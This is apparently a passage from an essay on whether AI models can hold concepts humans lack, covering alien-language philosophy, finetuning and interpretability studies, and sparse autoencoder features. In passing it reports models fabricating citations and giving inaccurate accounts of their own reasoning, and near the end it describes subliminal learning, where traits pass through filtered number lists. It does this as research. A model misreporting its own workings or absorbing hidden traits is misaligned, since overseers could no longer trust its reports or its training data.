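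Eklund uses the philosopher Agustín Rayo's example of a language with unfamiliar logical categories. Its sentences are strings of symbols that all belong to one category. Each string corresponds to a set of *possible worlds*, or complete ways things might be, and is true if the actual world is in that set. The symbols help to select the set without naming or describing things, much as the numbers in a pair of coordinates help to select a point.

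A toy version, far simpler than Rayo's, has two symbols, *a* and *b*, and four possible worlds:

| String | True when it is |
|---|---|
| *aa* | raining and windy |
| *ab* | raining and calm |
| *ba* | dry and windy |
| *bb* | dry and calm |

The symbol *a* has no meaning by itself. It selects the rainy worlds when it comes first and the windy worlds when it comes second.

Eklund asks whether a system like Rayo's is a system of representation. Strings can easily be paired with sets of worlds, but so can the books on a shelf, and this wouldn't make the books represent anything new. Perhaps strings represent worlds only if some thinker could use them to do so.

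He also asks whether the language differs from ours in more than surface form. The toy version probably doesn't, since *ab* looks like shorthand for "it is raining and it is calm". Similarly, "mortal senile wise" is not an English sentence, but Eklund notes that speakers could adopt a convention that it means that something is mortal, senile and wise. In another of his examples, a sentence consists of two predicates, such as "*FG*", and is true when as many things are *F* as are *G*. Its speakers are arguably just saying that two groups are equal in number. Eklund adds that people may find this reading natural only because of how their own languages work.

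Eklund (2024) explains in *Three Kinds of Alienness* why it is difficult to prove by example that a machine's contents could differ from ours. If you explain an alien sentence in familiar terms, a sceptic can say that the sentence was never alien. If you explain it in alien terms, the sceptic can doubt that the terms mean anything.

Eklund considers several ways to settle such cases. One is to say that matching strings with sets of worlds is enough for representation, and that surface differences are enough to make a language alien. Another is to start with a theory of what sentences express. If every basic claim consists of objects with a property or relation, for instance, then no language can express alien basic claims. A third is to look at how the thinker understands the sentences. If everyone who used "*ab*" had to think of it as a familiar sentence with a familiar structure, the language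 would be alien only on the surface. Eklund is not sure how attractive he finds this last approach, although much of the later argument about AI depends on it.

Eklund thinks alien languages are possible. He accepts that critics might explain away Rayo's language and every other example, so he relies mainly on asking "why not?" and on rejecting particular arguments that such languages are impossible. Davidson wrote that nobody can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, and Lewis wrote that semantics without truth conditions is not semantics. Eklund replies that Davidson seems to have considered only familiar languages, and that Lewis's remark may likewise be true only of those. Some other language might aim at provability, for example, where ours aims at truth.

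Eklund also suggests a way to find languages that are at least somewhat alien. Philosophers have produced many false theories of how predicates work. A theory that is false of English predicates could be true of some other possible linguistic device, which would work differently from our predicates.

"Why not?" is a reasonable answer to people who have merely generalised from English, but it gives less support to the idea that a thinker could use an alien language. To show that, one would also have to explain how the language's symbols came to mean what they do, and Eklund's recipe doesn't explain this.

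We also learn little about whether people could grasp what a language expresses from how alien it is in Eklund's sense. Rayo's language has an unfamiliar structure, but its sentences have ordinary truth conditions, and in simple cases we can state them in English. People could not use a grue-like predicate with ten thousand clauses, even though it is not alien at all by Eklund's standard.

### Text that only looks like English

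Eklund's most direct suggestion about AI starts from the work of Gabe Dupre, a philosopher of linguistics. Dupre defends Noam Chomsky's well-known view that people acquire language largely through innate structures specific to language. Language models learn with general methods instead. If Dupre is right, Eklund speculates, a model's sentences might lack the structure of the English sentences they resemble and have only the sort of structure found in Rayo's strings, such as "Mortal senile wise."

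Eklund has serious doubts about this. A model's output has structure in the ordinary sense, because some strings of words are well formed and others are not, and we can explain the difference by sorting words into kinds. A system with only general learning methods could also learn English with exactly its usual structure. The speculation also seems to assume that a sentence's structure depends on how its user thinks, which Eklund regards as shaky. He says it may well be most reasonable to hold that the model's sentences have the same semantics as ours.

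These doubts seem right for models that write English, because pretraining strongly favors learning whatever structure helps predict English. Eklund's suggestion is more plausible for a language an AI system develops for itself. Human text would not guide its grammar, and he sees no reason to assume it would be built like ours.

### Understanding a sentence and knowing what it means

Suppose people notice that a red light on an AI system flashes for some objects and not others, and they can't tell what the objects that trigger it have in common. They could introduce a word for whatever it is. Cappelen and Dever use the word "gloobish" and distinguish two ways of defining it.

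"Gloobish" could mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone could use this word immediately, but they would gain no new content. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means and still not know what Homer said. Alternatively, "gloobish" could mean the feature itself, with the system only determining which feature that is. People would then gain a new content, but Cappelen and Dever are not sure that this is possible. People often use words whose meanings depend on experts, as when they talk about diseases they can't diagnose, but perhaps this works only if the expert knows something, and a machine may not.

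Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, applies the method to an extreme case. If angels used the word "flurg" for something no human language has a word for, an English speaker could say, "Let *F* refer to whatever the angels refer to with 'flurg'." English speakers would then seem able to talk about anything that angels can.

In *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund anticipates this move and answers that *F* might refer to what the angels refer to without representing it in the same way. For example, "Socrates is wise" displays an object with a property, but a single letter "A" defined to mean the same thing would not. Richardson replies that it could if the crossbar of the "A" stood for Socrates and the rest of the letter stood for being wise. The letter would then display the same structure as the sentence. So one could also stipulate that *F* has whatever structure matters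 in "flurg".

The example of the letter works because we already know about Socrates and wisdom, and can assign each to a part. With "flurg", we would be asking for a structure without knowing what it was. Richardson concedes that people may be unable to do this in practice and claims only that it is possible in principle.

But Richardson agrees that something would be missing, and attributes the lack to the speaker. You understand a sentence *indirectly* if you know that it means such-and-such, and *directly* if you think or believe what it says when you hear it. On this account, a language is alien if understanding all of it directly takes mental abilities that people don't use to understand human languages. Richardson holds that people could understand such a language indirectly but might be unable to understand it directly.

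The distinction is useful, but indirect understanding can amount to very little. If all you know is that "flurg" refers to whatever angels use it to refer to, you are no better off than the person with the word "iliadic". A researcher who finds and numbers a direction in a model's activations is somewhat better off, because she can also look at the inputs that activate it and try to learn from them.

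A language can be alien in Richardson's sense and still be understandable to humans. Richardson imagines a language that people can understand directly only by forming mental images. If ordinary languages don't require imagery, this language is alien, even though many people can form images. Richardson uses "ineffable" for what humans cannot represent by any means, and only that would correspond to a concept humans cannot grasp.

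### One world or several

In 2024 the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argued that language models build "a world" of their own, not "the world". Fazi draws on Immanuel Kant's idea of *synthesis*, the act of combining many representations into a single whole. A language model turns words into lists of numbers and organises them by their relations to one another. It has no senses, so Fazi holds that its words do not refer to anything outside it. A model can link the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

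In a reply, *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson agrees that models produce real language, and do so by synthesis, but thinks that a self-contained machine world would be a conceptual scheme of the kind Davidson showed to be unintelligible. For example, if a model hallucinates, citing a court case that never happened as if it were real, we can call this a mistake only because we take most of its words, including "court", to be about the same things as ours.

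Denson also explains how a system without senses could be connected to our world through the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text. Training breaks the link between any one belief and any one output, but the beliefs still shape the output as a whole. A model trained on enough poems and memoirs from the Mediterranean might associate "mare" with childhood just as well as most speakers do.

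Fazi (2025) argues in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that hallucinations are errors only for the people who read them. For the model, a false citation is a probable continuation like any other. People and models exchange tokens, but not necessarily meanings. Fazi distinguishes the human world, the machine's world, and a third that the two share. Visitors from another planet would likewise have their own world, even if we managed to build a common space with them. Fazi denies that this is relativism and appeals to Kuhn's later, local notion of incommensurability.

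Denson's argument about hallucinations is stronger than Fazi's. A model's output can be false even if the model registers no error, just as a stopped clock can show the wrong time. Whether a legal citation is false depends on what its words mean and what happened in court. If the conventions of English fix what the words mean, nothing inside the model can make the citation true. Fazi says that, from the model's perspective, outputs are true if they cohere with its internal representations. That would make many fabrications true, and it is hard to see why we should call this coherence truth.

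But Denson's argument is about the text that models produce. Denson says that turning a model's internal numbers into words is not translation, and concludes that we have little reason to think the computer has a conceptual scheme. That conclusion needs more support if a thing can have concepts without a language. Two systems can also sort the same world into different categories.

In 2021, Fazi objected that researchers who try to explain the behavior of deep learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, often assume that a machine's abstractions can be put into human terms. Fazi argued that human and machine representations are incommensurable because people are living things with experiences and machines are not, which leaves the two without common ground. Fazi described comparing them as difficult and necessary, not as impossible.

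The difference in origin doesn't show that the resulting concepts differ. The retinal network has no experience in common with an ophthalmologist, yet researchers who studied it found differences that ophthalmologists could learn to see. Another abstraction in the same network may remain unexplained despite every attempt. The lack of shared experience is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to examine that abstraction to find out.

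## How could training on human text produce a concept that the text never names?

The retinal network learned from photographs, but a language model in pretraining learns from sentences that people wrote. There is a simple argument that it therefore can't acquire concepts those people lacked. Because the model imitates sentences that express human concepts, it could recombine those concepts in ways nobody has tried, but it would have no material for a new one.

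In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which gives people access to what others already know. They think a learner needs contact with the outside world to discover something new. One of their test problems was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, given a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. Over a series of such problems, adults chose the useful object 96% of the time and young children 85%, while the models did much worse. In the coffee problem, the models chose the lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't protect the fingers from heat.

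Those models date from early 2023 or before, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone has a new concept. A child who picks the plant pot is using familiar concepts in a new way, and a model could do that too even if the sceptical argument is right.

### Prediction and imitation

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, which can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where he objects to the word "imitate". Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that someone multiplied to get it. Anyone with a computer can write such a page, but a model reads the product first, so it would have to factor the number to predict the primes. Similarly, predicting the mistakes that someone makes without trying takes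 a good understanding of how they think.

So training still rewards improvement after a model has matched the people who wrote the text. A given model may not improve that far, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't factor large numbers at a glance. A commenter on the essay adds that whether models think differently from people depends more on their task being different than on its being harder. That seems right, since a pocket calculator beats people at long division with a procedure that people designed.

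More importantly for new concepts, text carries traces of things its authors never noticed or never meant to record. People who write about colours rarely say how alike any two of them look. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as human perception arranges the colours.

Line breaks are a more mundane example. In text with lines of fixed width, a new line begins when the next word won't fit, so a model that predicts line breaks needs to know how many characters the current line already has, a number that nobody writes down. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions. Asking Claude about the count would not have revealed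 the curve. The count is easy to put into words, as "characters since the last line break", so by the three grades it is an unnamed concept.

Traces like these can lead a model to human concepts as easily as to concepts humans lack. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), a powerful enough learner exposed to language will recover many of the conceptual and causal structures that support human thought. The colour words are a good example. A numerical example can help explain why training might also favour a distinction that people have never drawn.

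### Two groups of writers

Suppose two equally large groups of people learned to write from different schoolbooks, both long forgotten. After a certain word, one group uses continuation A 90% of the time and continuation B otherwise. The other group uses A only 10% of the time. Nobody has noticed the difference, so no text mentions it.

A model that is blind to the groups sees A half the time, so it can do no better than give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Measured in bits, its loss at every occurrence of the word is

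−log₂ 0.5 = 1.

A model that knows the writer's group gives the likelier continuation a probability of 0.9. It loses −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits when that continuation appears, and −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits when the other one does. Its average loss is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47.

Knowing the group therefore lowers the loss by about 0.53 bits each time the word occurs. Training adjusts the model's numbers to lower the loss, so it tends to separate the two groups.

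The model has to infer the group from the rest of the document. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each document as beginning with the random choice of a hidden variable, such as the writer's task or intent, on which the words then depend. In our example, the hidden variable is the schoolbook. If the writer has already followed the word with A once, the chance that she belongs to the A-favouring group is 90%, and the expected loss at the next occurrence falls from 1 bit to about 0.68 bits.

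A model could get that saving without representing the groups, by repeating whatever the writer did last time. Representing the groups becomes worthwhile when they differ in several habits. Suppose four words divide the writers in the same way, and the first three have all appeared in a document with the continuation that one group prefers. The writer then almost certainly belongs to that group. If the fourth word now appears for the first time, a model that tracks the groups loses only about 0.47 bits on its continuation, while a model with a separate copying rule for each word loses a full bit. The more habits the writers got from their schoolbooks, the more a model gains from a single internal variable that covers them all.

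Whether a model learns such a variable also depends on how often the words occur. If they are rare, the saving is tiny, and a model with limited capacity may do better to learn something else.

The example doesn't show that the distinction would become a concept, because the model might use it only to predict four words. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that even facts a model can recall are sometimes useless for further learning. For example, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe. Then they *finetuned* models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to link some places with their continent's animal. A model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, if it can build on what it knows about continents.

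Across eleven models and 70 sets of facts, a model's recall of the original facts predicted its success at building on them less well than how easily a simple linear formula could read them from its activations. Within each model, this readability correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92. Mehri and Schütze call facts that a model can recall but not build on *inert*. A distinction that a model tracks only to predict a few words might also be inert.

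In this example, people could state the distinction once they knew about the schoolbooks, by saying that one group was "taught from the first book." But the arithmetic would be the same if the two groups differed in a way that no existing words could express.

### Fodor's puzzle

It is hard to see how a learner could acquire a distinction that existing concepts can't express. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that no learner could. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) reconstructs the version of his argument in his 2008 book *LOT 2*. Fodor says that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about which things it applies to, for example that it applies to things that are green or triangular. But nobody can test this hypothesis without already being able to think of things as green or triangular. The learner must therefore have the concept before learning it. Fodor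 sees no other way learning could work, so he concludes that nobody learns any concept.

Margolis and Laurence answer with the example of a dancer who has missed a class and tries to learn a Scottish country dance by watching. She corrects her idea of the sequence move by move. When she spots the last missing move, she is already certain of the dance, although she hasn't yet put the whole sequence together in her mind. She has tested hypotheses and gained a concept she lacked at the start. This explains how someone could learn a concept composed of familiar parts, which in our terms is an unnamed concept at most, but not how anyone could learn a concept that isn't composed of them.

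Susan Carey proposes an explanation of how children acquire number concepts they could not previously express. A child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008), Carey calls such a string a placeholder structure, because its symbols get all their meaning from their roles within it. Children can also keep track of a few objects and notice when someone adds one. At some point the child sees a parallel between moving to the next word in the list and adding one more object. After that, "seven" can mean one more than six, which neither the word list nor the tracking of objects could express. Carey calls this process *bootstrapping* and presents it as a reply to Fodor (Carey 2014).

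The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts Carey's account of how children acquire whole-number concepts. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think bootstrapping is only one way to do so.

Neural networks offer a more direct way out of Fodor's puzzle. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea discusses NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. Its trainers corrected only its choice of sounds. Before training, the activations in its middle layer showed no relevant grouping. Afterwards they formed two clusters, one for vowels and one for consonants. The learning process never involved a hypothesis that a letter was a vowel. Each correction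 slightly changed the network's connection weights, and the clusters formed because they helped it choose the right sounds.

Training can give a network a concept it didn't have before. A network with random weights doesn't sort vowels from consonants, even if training could make it do so. Fodor could reply that nothing the network acquires is really new, because its design already determines every pattern it could ever learn, and in 2008 he suggested something similar about the brain. But being able to learn a concept is different from having it. A network's design does limit what it can learn. Brains presumably have such limits too, and there is no obvious reason why the two sets of limits should be the same.

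Carey's account seems to fit language models in part, because they begin with tokens that mean nothing to them and learn how the tokens relate to one another. Since these placeholders come from human writing, a model that acquired concepts only by bootstrapping from them would probably end up with concepts for which people have words. NETtalk is a better precedent for a concept that the text never names, since it needed no symbol for "vowel". However, its two clusters are a weaker example of concepts, because it could use them only for pronunciation. Shea allows that many networks have representations that fall short of concepts.

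### Working out what the examples leave unstated

Language models can sometimes do much more than NETtalk with what they pick up in training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place, and the distances included random errors, so no single example revealed the answer. The researchers then asked the model which city the name stood for, without showing it the examples or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city, such as Paris, 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the local food.

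In other tests, models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions wrote correct definitions of many of them, even an unusual one like *x* + 883. Models trained on individual coin flips gave some indication of how biased the coin was. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time.

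These models learned something that no training example stated, but in each case they were identifying something humans already had a concept of, such as Paris, *x* + 883 or a probability of 0.8. The test most like the two groups of writers used a pair of unnamed functions, for example "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". Each training document applied one of the two without indicating which. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly, though better than chance, when asked to pick the two functions from a list.

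Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, that finetuning a model on similar tasks often amounted to adding nearly the same list of numbers to its activations whatever it was reading. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to this added direction included "cautious" and "lowering". They suspect that finetuning steers a model towards a concept it already has, which would support the sceptic's view. But the evidence is less clear for cities and functions, where the learned direction had little in common with the expected one from the code name to the real name. Repeating the training also produced different directions.

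A better test uses a distinction that nobody has drawn before. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on example choices between options such as two flats. Each choice followed randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models saw only the choices and couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The researchers then asked the models to report the weights.

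In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) followed how a model develops the ability to report preferences it has learned. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, including a Gregor Samsa with strong preferences about the noise and price of washing machines. Early in training, the weights that the model's choices implied for attributes like these correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. By then the model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than it had at first. The researchers suspect that the model can report a preference only if it is available early enough for later layers to put it into words.

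The model was using a distinction well before it could describe it. No text names a random set of five weights either, so Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines is an unnamed concept in that sense. It is not a very interesting one, though, and anyone can write it down as five numbers.

Models' descriptions of themselves are less reliable outside such experiments. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with scores of 0.35 and 0.24. Most of what a model says about itself seems to be general knowledge of how AI systems behave. Random weights avoid this problem because a model can't guess them from general knowledge. Researchers have also begun to train models to report what they learned from finetuning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents one such method but leaves open whether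 the reports are introspection in a strict sense.

An accurate description of a concept may still be of little use to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Google's Gemma model and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to most people, but it cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model that had not been trained on the new word. People already have the concept of brevity and lacked only this odd use of a familiar word.

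### When success replaces resemblance

In pretraining, learning a distinction can lower a model's loss only if the distinction helps predict what people wrote. Reinforcement learning does not have this restriction, because an answer's score need not depend on whether a person would have written it.

Suppose a model has to solve two equally common types of problem that nobody has told apart. One method solves 90% of the problems of one type and 10% of the other, and a second method does the reverse. A model that can't tell the types apart will succeed half the time whichever method it uses, while one that can will pick the better method for each type and succeed 90% of the time. Training therefore favours learning the distinction, even if it never affected anything people wrote.

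The argument from imitation is much weaker here, at least when the reward comes from an automatic check. If it comes from people's ratings, human judgement still guides the model. Yiu and colleagues hold that discovery depends on testing ideas against the world, and running a program is a small test of this kind, because a crash can show that the model was wrong. AlphaZero went further and learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing keeps the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer, close to ordinary usage, and odd words have appeared there.

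The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that an AI system built to do a task well will develop abstractions that people don't use, if those are more useful for the task. It predicts this for mathematics and physics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones, but not for dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Developing new abstractions also takes computation, so a system might keep using the old ones for some time.

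Language models in particular may keep relying on old concepts during reinforcement learning, because it usually starts from a pretrained model. Training can reward only answers that the model sometimes produces, and at first these resemble human text. Developers often also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) suggests how much a model can improve by using concepts it already has. The researchers froze a model and trained a single list of numbers to add to its activations at one layer. At many layers, this alone recovered a substantial part of the improvement that came from training the whole model. The list is tiny compared with the billions of numbers in the model, so most of that improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. If reinforcement learning gave the model any new concepts, they are more likely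 to account for the improvement that the list didn't recover.

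## What distinctions have been found in AI models that people do not share?

Researchers who compare a model's concepts with people's usually start with human concepts, because they can only test for concepts they can describe. Their results show roughly how much the two sets overlap, but not what the model's other concepts are.

### How well models' concepts match ours

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the concepts that the language model LLaMA3-70B forms when it reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model has to give the word that fits a description. After 24 examples, it gave the right word 89% of the time. The researchers also recorded the model's activations and measured which concepts lay close together. This arrangement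 hardly changed with more examples, with a correlation of 0.97 between the arrangements after 24 and 120 examples. Other models that did well at the task arranged the concepts in much the same way.

The model also arranges concepts in a fairly human way. Distances between its concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's activations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The activations failed to predict almost half the choices, but people also disagree with each other about such pictures.

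The match is worse for anything to do with the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales were for qualities such as how exciting a word is, and others were for how much a person experiences the thing it names, such as a flower, through smell or movements of the torso. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 cases on scales that did not involve the senses or movement, compared with 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Models trained on images as well as text did better on scales related to vision.

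A model that misjudges how much people smell flowers lacks part of a human concept, but that is no reason to think it has learned something about flowers that we haven't. These results, like many reports that machines "think differently", are mostly about what only humans have, which is H − M in Kim's diagram.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) argues for a difference in kind. The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s, and grouped the items by how more than 40 models represented them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the human categories at about 0.55. But the models matched human judgements of typicality poorly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In most models, the closeness of an item's representation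 to that of its category's name correlated with such judgements at less than 0.2.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Putting things into categories saves storage but loses detail, so they score a set of categories by adding two costs:

*L* = complexity + distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For example, eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The groups derived from the models scored lower on the two measures combined than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly.

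This comparison seems to favour the models, because the distances come from their own representations and the grouping procedure works by making those same distances small. Human categories would probably have scored worse even if the models had organised the items as people do. The weak results for typicality are better evidence of a difference, but typicality is another human distinction that the models capture badly.

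To show that a model has a concept people lack, researchers would have to find the concept itself, then show that the model uses it and that it isn't a product of the method that found it. Its grade then depends largely on whether anyone can state it in words.

### Features that nobody can label

Sparse autoencoders seem a good place to look for such distinctions, since they pick out features without anyone specifying them in advance. Another language model usually then reads passages that activate a feature and suggests a label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking these labels, which three experts used on 16,384 features from Gemma 2. The experts judged that the labels fitted 45% to 51% of the features, and that 43% to 46% of the features were active on passages with no discernible pattern.

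Nearly all of these 7,000 candidates for unknown concepts were identified by a classifier trained on the experts' choices, and it did not sort features very well. Each expert personally judged only 16 to 25 features to be patternless. One of the researchers later worked out reference answers for 233 features with help from a language model. Against these, the experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 out of 1, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29, though these features were harder than average for the classifier.

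Some features seem patternless at first but turn out to have a pattern. One expert doubted the label "missing" because few of the passages seemed to fit, and later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted". Other features have an odd pattern. One was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Like grue, this category is easy to define but useless to think with. It probably results from how the autoencoder is trained. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once, so when it already has a feature for "state", it can use one fewer by leaving that word out of the more general feature.

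Retraining the autoencoder can catch such artefacts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, changing only the random starting point. A feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others on average, so reports that only a fraction of features reappear after retraining may understate how many do. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared tended to respond to fragments of spelling and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

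Yet together the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space every time, so they were not pure noise. The individual directions within that region changed, much as two surveyors could map the same field with grids laid at different angles. If this is what happens, there may be no answer to what one of these features means, because the tool determines how the model's region is divided into directions.

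An autoencoder can also yield plausible features when there is little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that labels for features from a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score close to labels for features from a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Labels for its features still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

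Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, which they made by mixing 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder would therefore probably miss a concept that a model used only occasionally.

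*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that it is inconsistent to claim that many features match human concepts and that others are uninterpretable. Both claims could be true, but scores that random weights can nearly match are weak evidence for either.

In at least one case, features that many people suspected of being artefacts turned out to be real. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features of a smaller Gemma model that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which makes them hard to label. They erased the part of the activation space that these features covered and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Very few such features appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others made the model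 favour words starting with a particular letter. Erasing one feature changed how widely the model spread probability across possible next tokens. Each of these features can be described in a short phrase, so they are at most concepts that people have not named.

The strangest of these features come in opposing pairs whose meaning seems to change from text to text. In one passage, one feature in a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. When the researchers strengthened one feature while the model was writing, the text often moved towards what that feature had stood for in the passage. For the pairs where this worked best, an automated judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the new text with examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when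 the examples came from other passages.

The English phrases "the former" and "the latter" work similarly, standing for whatever the writer has just mentioned. If the comparison is right, these features are unnamed concepts too. But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each feature has a single, very general meaning that covers both casinos and healthcare and that nobody has been able to describe. Such a meaning would be a more serious candidate for a learnable new concept.

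Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequently active features. There isn't enough evidence to grade the rest, or the thousands of features that Kim and colleagues' experts could not label. An unlabelled feature may have no pattern, a complicated pattern that ordinary words could describe, or a pattern that needs a new concept. Better labelling methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a sentence and back, might let researchers tell these cases apart.

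### Unfamiliar ways of adding

Arithmetic provides clearer examples, because researchers have sometimes worked out the whole method. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network that had learned to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition the numbers start again at 0 after 112, as the hours start again after 12. The network represented each number as a position on several circles and added by rotating. To score a possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, it in effect calculated

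cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

for several values of *w*, each of them a whole number of turns divided by 113. All these cosines reach their maximum of 1 together only when *c* is the right answer. Erasing the few values of *w* that the network relied on ruined its answers, while erasing the others did no harm, so the circles were part of how it worked.

Hardly anyone adds this way, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the idea, and the formula uses only school trigonometry. So the network's representation of number is an unnamed concept. Someone who looked at one of the circles without knowing the method might see only a list of numbers that activate it, with nothing obvious in common. Other unlabelled features may also look meaningless to people who don't know the method behind them.

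Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has its own way of adding 36 and 59. It uses two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out that 6 plus 9 gives a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children are taught at school. People can easily understand the method it actually used, but the researchers had to look inside the model to find it.

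### Patterns in pictures

The adversarial images that Buckner discusses provided an early candidate for distinctions that no person could make. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained new networks on such images, labelling each image as what an earlier network had mistaken it for. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and so on, so the new networks could only have learned from the slight alterations.

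Later work has weakened the claims that these patterns are real and that people can't see them. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, which suggests that they are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat somewhat more often than chance, even though neither copy looked like a cat.

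The networks use these patterns, and nobody has managed to put most of them into words. But people may respond to some of them without noticing, so we can't conclude that the patterns are beyond human understanding. They also may not be concepts, because a network might use them only to choose a label.

### Numbers that pass on a love of owls

Language models can also pick up signals that people don't notice. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers. Then they finetune a "student", a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. Afterward, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

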